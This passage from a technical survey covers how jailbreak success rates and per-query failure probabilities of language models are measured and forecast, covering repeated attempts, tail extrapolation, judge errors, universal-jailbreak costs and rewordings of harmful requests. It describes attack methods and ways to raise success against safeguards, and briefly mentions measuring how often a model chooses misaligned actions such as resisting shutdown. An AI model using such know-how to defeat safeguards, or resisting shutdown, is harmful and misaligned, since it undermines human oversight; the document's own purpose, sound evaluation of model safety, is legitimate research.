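The fitted distribution implies that about 19% of requests should have exactly one success in ten attempts, but only 6% do. This shows that the Beta distribution is wrong, but not what should replace it. If the second half of the requests had p = 0.01% instead of zero, ten attempts on each request would produce almost the same counts. The share of requests with at least one success would then be 55% at 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% at 100,000.

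More generally, any exact forecast beyond the tested number of attempts needs an assumption about how p is distributed across requests. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that when every item gets t trials, the distribution of success counts depends only on the first t moments of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. Success at N depends on the first N moments, because expanding (1 − p)ᴺ gives powers of p up to pᴺ. For example, a 50% success rate with one attempt per request could mean that every request has p = 50%, or that half always break and half never do. A second attempt would raise success to 75% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the other.

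Feng and colleagues suggest a modified model in which a share π of requests has p = 0 and the rest follow a Beta distribution. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π. *Depth, Not Breadth* used this model because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, but the Beta distribution still fitted the remaining requests poorly.

Kazdan and colleagues instead change how the evaluator allocates attempts. Their method tries the request with the fewest successes so far and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. Once every breakable request has succeeded once, all further attempts go to those that have never succeeded. The likelihood remains valid because each choice depends only on earlier results. In their simulation of the list in which half the requests are unbreakable, forecasts approached the true value much faster than when every request got the same number of attempts.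 The gain is small when most requests are hard, because few attempts can be moved away from easy ones.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues use the failure probability p(x) of each of m test queries to forecast the value of p(x) that only one query in n exceeds, where n is much larger than m. Even if none of 1,000 test queries usually produces a failure, the highest failure probabilities among them can indicate how fast the risk rises among rarer queries.

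They first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5 and 50% has a score of 0.4. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a line drawn through the scores always predicts a valid probability. The forecast takes three steps.

1. Take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate what share of all queries exceeds each one. Among 1,000 queries, the share for the highest score is about 1/1,000 and for the tenth about 10/1,000.
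2. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares: log(share above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

Suppose the fitted line gives a score of −2 for the riskiest query in 1,000, and the score rises by 0.5 each time the queries become ten times rarer. A score of −2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.06%. The riskiest query in 100,000 has a score of −1 and a failure probability of 6.6%, and the riskiest in ten million has a score of 0 and a failure probability of 37%.

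Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample, suitably rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the share is a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. They expect a similar pattern because drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation.

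The analogy isn't a proof, and the line can bend within the forecast range even when the maximum is Gumbel-type. The normal distribution belongs to this type, but its tail keeps getting steeper. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, a line through the values that one query in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed (2.33 and 3.09) would forecast 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26.

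### Tests of the straight line

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. They defined failure as producing one specific sentence containing the harmful information, because the exact probability of that sentence can be computed without sampling. They split the queries into test sets of up to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

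They measured error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true probability, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 for the straight line and 2.4 for a log-normal alternative, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The straight line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The straight line underestimated the true probability in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. An underestimate can make an unsafe model look safe.

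Larger tests helped the straight line much more than the log-normal fit. The table averages the errors over all deployment sizes.

| Test queries | Error of the straight line | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

The ten highest scores are the top 1% of 1,000 queries but the top 10% of 100, so 100 queries may provide little information about the extreme tail.

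The probability of one exact sentence is much lower than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest failure probability in the test as the forecast. The task was easier than in the main experiment because the probabilities were larger and the deployment sets had at most 10,000 queries. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three-quarters of the time.

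The method also did well at forecasting how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The queries differed in their system prompts, the instructions that set up the assistant's role. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined answers to several questions into one score, the two methods performed about equally well.

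*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes a related forecast of the chance that the riskiest of n queries has a failure probability above a given threshold. It reliably predicted the results for 70% of its 7,725 reworded harmful requests from the other 30%. But the larger set was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolated to sets up to 900 times as large as the test set.

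### Do the test and deployment queries match?

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in their main experiment because the same model wrote all the queries about a substance from the same instructions. Real users' queries vary more, and attackers can change theirs in response to the target model's answers.

Even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the forecast can be far too low if a dangerous kind of query is rare. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a type that fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of that type, but a deployment of 90,000 almost certainly contains several. If the test contains none, the line describes only the common queries.

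Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found underestimates of this kind on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

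They divide the forecast error into random noise, the curvature of the tail, and the effect of rare query types that the test missed. The noise usually pushes forecasts up, because the highest test score tends to be rarer than assumed in the fit. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature can push the forecast up or down, and missed query types always push it down.

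Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the effect of a real difference between the test and deployment prompts, using a game in which prompts are meant to extract a password from a model. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

SABER depends on a similar assumption. Feng and colleagues note that α and β describe one list of requests under one attacker, target model and judge, and that changing the list may change every forecast.

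Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the straight-line forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and greatly reduced the highest leak probability. The training needs a safeguard because a model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a run without the safeguard and with a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

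## How should repeated attempts be scored?

The same test results can be scored in several ways, and the choice of score can affect which attack looks more dangerous. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of success on every attempt at every request, while attack B always succeeds on 40% of requests and never on the others.

| Score | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 | 30% | 40% |
| Success at 10 | 97% | 40% |
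| Success on all 10 attempts | 0.0006% | 40% |
| Attempts per request needed to break half the requests | 2 | never happens |

Attack B does better with a single attempt or when every attempt has to succeed, but Attack A does better when the attacker has two or more attempts and needs only one to succeed.

### Which score fits which threat?

Success at 1 equals the average chance of success per attempt. It suits a user who asks once, or a service that closes an account after the first suspicious request. Success at k suits an attacker who can try k times and recognise a useful answer. Ideally k matches a real limit, such as the number of requests a service accepts before it blocks someone. If nobody knows the limit, the whole curve of success against k is more informative than any one point.

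Success on all k attempts matters to someone who wants to pass a prompt on to others or build it into software that runs unattended. An evaluator can also fix the success rate and report how many attempts, or how much computation, it takes to reach it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that complies on the first attempt and another that refuses nine times and then complies. Both score 100% at ten attempts, although the second takes ten times the effort. Reporting the cost in money suits an attacker choosing between services with different prices.

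Rankings also reverse in real tests. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues described earlier, random character changes succeeded less often than a trained attacker when each had one attempt, but more often when each had 15 attempts.

The ranking of models can also change with the number of answers sampled per request. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to adjust text added to a request. With one answer per request, it succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 32% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers, it succeeded on 73% and 65%. The test used 100 requests, so chance could explain these gaps between the models. The evidence from a variant of the attack is firmer. It succeeded on 37% of requests to both models with one answer, but on 84% for Gemma and 68% for Llama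 with 50.

### Success on every attempt

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts succeed with probability pᵏ. The average of pᵏ over requests falls as k grows, towards the share of requests on which the attack never fails.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak prompt as a success only if the judge labels it harmful in all of k evaluations. They tested four attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

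These results show how consistent the judge is rather than how reliably the prompts work. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, success on ten evaluations equalled success on one in every configuration. If the target model had written a new answer for each evaluation, some would almost certainly have been refusals. The decline therefore came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same answer. At a judge temperature of 1, one attack's success rate on ten evaluations was 32%, compared with 86% at temperature zero. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper describes its evaluation set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

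To measure whether a prompt works consistently, an evaluator has to send it to the target k times and judge each answer. Hughes and colleagues did this with prompts that had already succeeded.

How an attack selects its prompts also affects the score. When Monteuuis and colleagues kept only prompts that had passed ten checks in a row during the search, success on ten later evaluations was 12 to 30 points higher than when they required only one. Two papers can therefore report very different success rates for nominally the same attack.

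### Counting computation

A single attempt can hide a great deal of work. Beyer and colleagues treat an attack as a budget to divide between improving the prompt and sampling answers to it:

cost of all improvement steps + cost of all sampled answers ≤ B.

On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 answers. A 250-step run therefore takes about as much as sampling 23,000, but the usual procedure then samples only one answer to the final prompt. Moving computation from improving the prompt to sampling answers raised the success rate by up to 37 points with the same total computation. In some cases it matched the original success rate with about a hundredth of the computation.

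Success at 1 therefore understates what such an attacker could achieve with the same resources. It can also hide whether an attack's improvement steps make its prompts better. Of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently produced better prompts over time, so repeated sampling may account for much of the success of some methods. Beyer and colleagues also compared how 14 published attacks were scored. Some evaluations score one answer per request, while others score up to 90 or up to 10,000 and count the attack as successful if any answer succeeds. Two report an average over many answers instead. Beyer and colleagues recommend not comparing results with different sample counts, or at least labelling the counts clearly.

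Ehghaghi and colleagues plot attack success against computation and report how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half the requests. The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen 2.5, with up to ten steps per request. The template attack inserts the request into a randomly chosen prewritten text. Computation is in trillions of operations per request.

| Model size (parameters) | Template attack: success (%) | Template attack: computation for 50% | GCG: success (%) | GCG: computation for 50% |
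|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99 | 8.2 | 99 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 98 | 13.4 | 81 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 94 | 22.8 | 73 | 399.7 |

Under the template attack, the success rates are nearly equal but the computation almost triples. Under GCG, the computation rises 20-fold, mostly because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step takes about 14 times as much computation. Beyer and colleagues remove this effect by dividing computation by the number of parameters when they compare models. Total computation is more relevant to an attacker who pays for the hardware, and the divided figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether safety training worked.

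Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four types of attack on the same computation scale. They found that methods based on rewriting prompts were more efficient than those based on optimisation, and described the results with a saturating exponential. A curve of this type has the general form

success = L × (1 − exp(−C/C₀)),

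where C is the computation spent, L is the level at which success stops rising and C₀ sets how quickly it gets there. L and C₀ summarise an attack more fully than one success rate. But L describes only the range tested, since very hard requests can look unbreakable at small budgets.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Success at k allows a different prompt to succeed on each request, but an attacker may prefer one prompt that works on nearly all of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding one. It tests models in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. It calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

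The tests used 1,000 random combinations of 67 known jailbreak techniques. Each combination was tried on 8 requests per area, then on 24 if it succeeded on at least half, and then on all 72 if it again succeeded on at least half. The simplest measure of cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. In July 2026 this was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. An expert also put together 500 combinations by hand, of which 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

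A more elaborate estimate imagines an attacker who stops at the first universal jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. The formula also adjusts for near-copies, since ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

The dollar figures depend heavily on these assumptions. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber area, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, which appears to be the simple average. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who screens candidates first and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. Raising the threshold for "universal" above 75% lowers the estimate, because confirming a higher rate takes fewer samples, although a real attacker would expect to pay more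 for a more reliable jailbreak. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting tried, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a jailbreak would cost.

For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues give a lower bound of $14,200, using the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for zero failures. The figure is the same for Grok and Gemini in biology, where the random search also found nothing, so it seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any one model. The bound applies to attackers who draw from the same pool of techniques. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that learn from the model's replies, which they describe as more expensive but particularly effective against well-defended models.

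Judge errors also affect which jailbreaks pass the 75% threshold. In a check of 600 answers against human labels, the automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average. Some jailbreaks did pass in biology on an older Grok model, so the judge probably misses fewer successes when the answers are clearly harmful. The lack of universal biology jailbreaks may still partly reflect judge errors, but another likely reason is that filters blocked most biology requests before they reached the models.

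### When are two success rates comparable?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. A medical trial can't show that a new treatment is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate. To make that quantity explicit, they ask researchers to state what counts as a failure, what population of requests the test list represents, and what the attacker knows and can do.

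Chouldechova and colleagues first discuss a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B, in which a method that varies the sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first method sampled 392 answers per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one answer. If a model has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers a request, it has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 answers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the intermediate prompts it produced.

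Matching the amount of computation can also be fair, instead of matching the number of answers. GCG ran for 500 steps, which would take as much computation as generating 46,000 answers at the ratio Beyer and colleagues measured on a different Llama model. GCG had far fewer chances to succeed but probably used far more computation. Computation matters more if the attacker runs the model privately, and the number of answers does if a service limits queries.

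Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether sampling settings made the models less safe. They drew 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. Success at 1 stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but success at 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but raised its probability from almost zero on others, so more requests had a realistic chance of at least one success in 49 answers.

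A third example compares attacks with plain repetition. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks with about 50 tries per request. On Llama 2 7B, the best scored 88% and most scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same requests, unaltered, 50 times each at temperature 2 and got 83%. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the second study used a different judge and high temperatures can produce garbled answers that a judge may mislabel. Still, a new attack scored on its best of k attempts should at least have to beat k repeats of the unaltered request.

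A success rate can also be invalid if some of the requests are harmless, because a high rate may only mean that the model answers those. Chu and colleagues' list of 160 supposedly harmful requests includes a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work, and models answered 31% to 52% of the list without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the list's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in one case, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

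Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is α, the expected measured rate for one attempt is

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. The judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the first model's answers, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the second's. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that judges often mistook a particular way Claude 2.1 answered safely for a failure, and that this rarely happened with other models.

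### How judge errors add up

If a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags each answer independently with probability f, the apparent success at k is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

| False positive rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | nearly 100% |

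A judge with a false positive rate of 0.5% seems very accurate on single answers, but it would make a safe model appear to fail on 39% of requests with 100 attempts each, and on 99% with 1,000.

Real errors are spread less evenly across requests, which reduces the effect. If the judge misreads every answer to 0.5% of the requests and makes no other mistakes, apparent success stays at 0.5% regardless of the number of attempts. The table gives the highest apparent success for each average error rate, by the earlier convexity argument.

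The judge also seems to make far fewer mistakes on plain refusals than on the answers that jailbreaks produce, so an error rate measured on one kind of answer may not apply to another. Timm and colleagues also sent 360 harmful requests to each model ten times without any jailbreak, and counted a request if any answer passed the judge. If the judge had erred independently on 2.3% of answers, about 75 requests would have counted for a model that never failed. The actual counts were 15 for Grok 4.5, one each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for Claude Fable 5, whose filters blocked every request. Filters also blocked some requests to the other models, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

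Missed failures have less effect on success at k, because a later attempt can still count. If a judge misses 23.6% of failures at random and failures are rare, the attack needs about 1.3 times as many attempts to reach the same measured success. Missed failures affect success on all k attempts much more. At the same miss rate, an attack that always works would be judged successful on all of ten attempts only 7% of the time.

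### How reliable are judges, and what helps?

Estimates of judge reliability vary widely. Schwinn and colleagues' *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which Monteuuis and colleagues cite, found that judge models were on average only slightly better than chance at assessing answers to adversarial prompts. The judge that Timm and colleagues used agreed with people on 89% of answers. It had few false positives but many misses, partly because an answer had to pass three separate tests, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content.

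Human labels also contain mistakes. Timm and colleagues had reviewers recheck the 84 answers on which the judge and the original labels disagreed, without showing them either verdict. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 18, which lowered its estimated false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and its miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But rechecking only the disagreements can't reveal cases where both were wrong, so the revised rates may be too low.

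Beyer and colleagues checked 400 answers that their judge had flagged as harmful. Only 59% of those from the usual single-answer procedure were real successes, as were 54% of those from requests where just one of many sampled answers was flagged. Correcting for this lowered GCG's success on Gemma 3 1B from 25% to 20% with one answer, but only from 73% to 70% with 50. Most successful requests had several flagged answers, and the correction is based on the probability that at least one is a real success. With three flagged answers and independent errors, that probability is about 90%. If the judge tends to wrongly flag every answer to the same request, the probability is lower and the correction is too small.

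An evaluator who has measured the judge's error rates can correct a single-attempt rate by rearranging the earlier formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

In the example of two equally safe models, this turns both 60% and 46% back into 50%. It requires separate values of t and f for each model and attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting anyway.

For large k, correcting the average isn't enough, because the judge's false positive rate has to be extremely low. Keeping apparent success below 1% at 1,000 attempts requires a rate of about one in 100,000, and the judge would have to score about 300,000 safe answers without a mistake to show it is this accurate. Having people check the flagged answers is more practical. In a test with 1,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, a false positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about 800 answers, which is few enough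 to review, and reviewers can stop on each request once they confirm a real failure.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of the random variation in its verdicts but not its systematic mistakes. If a judge's verdicts vary randomly, requiring two positive verdicts can sharply reduce false positives. If the errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.5% becomes 0.0025%, and the chance that 1,000 failed attempts produce at least one apparent success falls from 99% to 2.5%. If the judge makes the same mistake each time, repeating it doesn't help, and the second verdict should come from a different judge or a person.

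### What does a reproducible score need?

FAR.AI's announcement notes that developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. Chouldechova and colleagues found that research papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. For another team to reproduce a score, a report needs to give:

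1. The list of requests, or how the evaluator drew them, and the reason that answering each one would be a failure.
2. The model version, system prompt, temperature, any truncation of unlikely tokens, the maximum answer length and any filters around the model.
3. Whether each attempt repeats a prompt, draws a new rewording or responds to earlier answers, and how much computation goes into preparing the prompts.
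4. The value of k, whether one success is enough or all k must succeed, and whether testing stops after the first success.
5. The judge's model, instructions, temperature, threshold and number of verdicts per answer, with its error rates for each target model and attack.
6. The number of attempts and successes on every request.

Monteuuis and colleagues treat the target model's temperature as optional, because in their tests it changed success by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. The results of Chouldechova and colleagues are a good reason to include it, since temperature greatly affected success within 49 attempts even where it barely changed success on a single attempt.

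The counts for each request let other researchers calculate scores that the original report didn't choose. If S of n independent attempts on a request succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts, for any k up to n, is

1 − C(n − S, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for k = 10 is 27%. The estimated chance that all k attempts succeed is C(S, k)/C(n, k), which is zero here for any k above 3. Averaging over requests gives the score for the whole list. Neither formula works if the evaluator stopped at the first success or if the attacker learned from earlier answers. In those cases, the report also has to give the order of the results.

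## Is a failure probability per query meaningful?

Success at k changes with the budget, the attack and the scoring rule. A simpler alternative is to report the probability underlying it, p(x), which is the chance of failure on one query. When the prompt, model, decoding settings and judge are all fixed, p(x) is an ordinary frequency, so two teams that each sample 10,000 answers with the same set-up should get similar shares of failures.

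### The case for a per-query figure

Engineers have long described software by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails on the next request. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula for a program that always treats the same request in the same way:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P_op(x) O(x), summed over all requests x.

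The operational profile P_op gives the probability P_op(x) that the next request is x, and O(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. For a language model, p(x) replaces O(x), and the result is a mean failure probability like F(q), but taken over everything users ask instead of the rewordings of one request.

A failure rate can be more useful than a list of known faults. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Similarly, a long list of prompts that can make a model fail is little help in estimating how often its users will see a failure.

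*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies this approach to safety tests. Its method, APST, sends each prompt many times and compares models by their share of failures. The test used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark built from risk categories in regulations and policies. Four models first answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. They then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A judge model labelled each answer safe, harmful, incoherent or "non-refusal", meaning that it never explicitly refused a harmful request, even if it gave no direct harmful instructions.

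Two of the models had almost the same benchmark score, 0.989 for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.978 for Gemma 3N E4B, where 1 is perfect. With 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Broadwater turns these into a forecast for Q queries:

expected failures = Q × p.

The table gives the forecasts for 100,000 queries under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
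|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1,262 | 5,361 | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or non-refusal | 1,715 | 19,504 | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, non-refusal or incoherent text | 7,821 | 19,504 | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS does better under every definition of failure, but its lead varies more than fourfold. Most of its failures are incoherent text, whereas most of Gemma's are non-refusals. GPT-OSS's failure rate also depended on temperature, falling from about 8% at zero to about 3% at 0.8, while the other models' rates hardly changed.

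Broadwater concludes that benchmarks with few answers per prompt hide these differences, but the number of answers can't explain the gap. An average over three answers per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but it isn't biased towards safety. The benchmark gives half a point for a non-refusal, so Gemma's results over 100 answers imply a score of about 0.88. The reported 0.978 is too far from that to be due to chance with 270 answers, so something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the scoring. The average can be estimated without repeated answers to each prompt, but they are needed to find out how failures are spread across prompts.

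The forecasts also assume that all 100,000 queries resemble the 90 test prompts, many of which are requests for something harmful. If only one query in 1,000 resembles them, and the model never fails on the rest, Gemma's expected failures fall from 19,504 to about 20. Broadwater describes the estimates as conditional on the kind of use tested.

### From one query to a million

If each of n independent queries fails with probability p, the expected number of failures is np and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The next table extends the earlier example of p = one in a million to other values of n.

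| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The two quantities are nearly equal when np is small but diverge as it grows. At a million queries, there is a 37% chance of no failures, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the same example and treats the chance of at least one failure as roughly np = 1, but np is the expected number of failures.

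At a billion queries, the total number of failures has a 95% chance of falling between about 940 and 1,060, so a company can plan for it, for instance by hiring enough people to handle complaints. Avoiding failure altogether is much harder. To keep the chance of any failure in a million queries below 1%, p must be below about one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this by plain sampling takes about 300 million answers without a failure.

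### The same request in other words

A failure probability belongs to one exact text, but different people word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without jailbreak techniques. (It refused to reword four others, which concerned biological hazards.) They estimated the failure probability of each of the 7,725 rewordings by importance sampling. The table shows the results for two requests they picked at random.

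| Request and model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| First request, Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| First request, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| First request, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second request, Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Second request, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Second request, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 25 rewordings of the second request raised its failure probability about two-million-fold. Someone who sends the original wording 100 times has a 0.001% chance of seeing a failure. If they instead send each rewording four times, the chance is at least 73%, and they don't need to know in advance which rewording is dangerous.

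Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings matter. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one failure rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison favours the rewordings, because Angell and colleagues had already sampled about 12,500 answers per request to find the worst of 25. They say the rewordings generally have the same meaning as the originals, but some of their published examples leave out a detail or a second question, which could make a request seem milder.

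An evaluator can respond by estimating p for many wordings instead of one. If the 25 rewordings of the second request are equally likely, Llama's mean failure probability is at least 0.28/25, or 1.1%, a far better guide to what users would see than one in eight million. The estimates can also predict the worst case among new queries. Let G(τ) be the share of tested queries whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

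1 − G(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of the tested queries exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new ones will. Angell and colleagues found that predictions from 30% of the rewordings matched the results for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had wordings in both parts. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the larger part is about one in 7,500. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of requests already tested, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

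The mean also depends on how often people use each wording. Zhao cites a finding that the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by up to 76 percentage points with the format of the prompt. The model is therefore sensitive to format, but its failure rate in use could still be low if hardly anyone uses the formats that lower accuracy. Zhao suggests estimating the frequencies from users' edits and the different ways they naturally phrase a request.

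### Who writes the prompts?

An average over different requests depends even more on its weights. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) bases its estimates on the operational profile and notes that a Python developer and a company selling a model to everyone need different profiles. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading-comprehension questions in the paper's tests. With the same model and judge, a user whose questions are 90% of the first kind would see a failure rate of about 13%, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 41%.

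The average therefore depends on the group of users, but it is still meaningful for that group. A company that knows roughly what its customers ask can weight its test results accordingly. If it knows only that between 10% and 90% of questions are of the first kind, it can report a failure rate between 13% and 41%.

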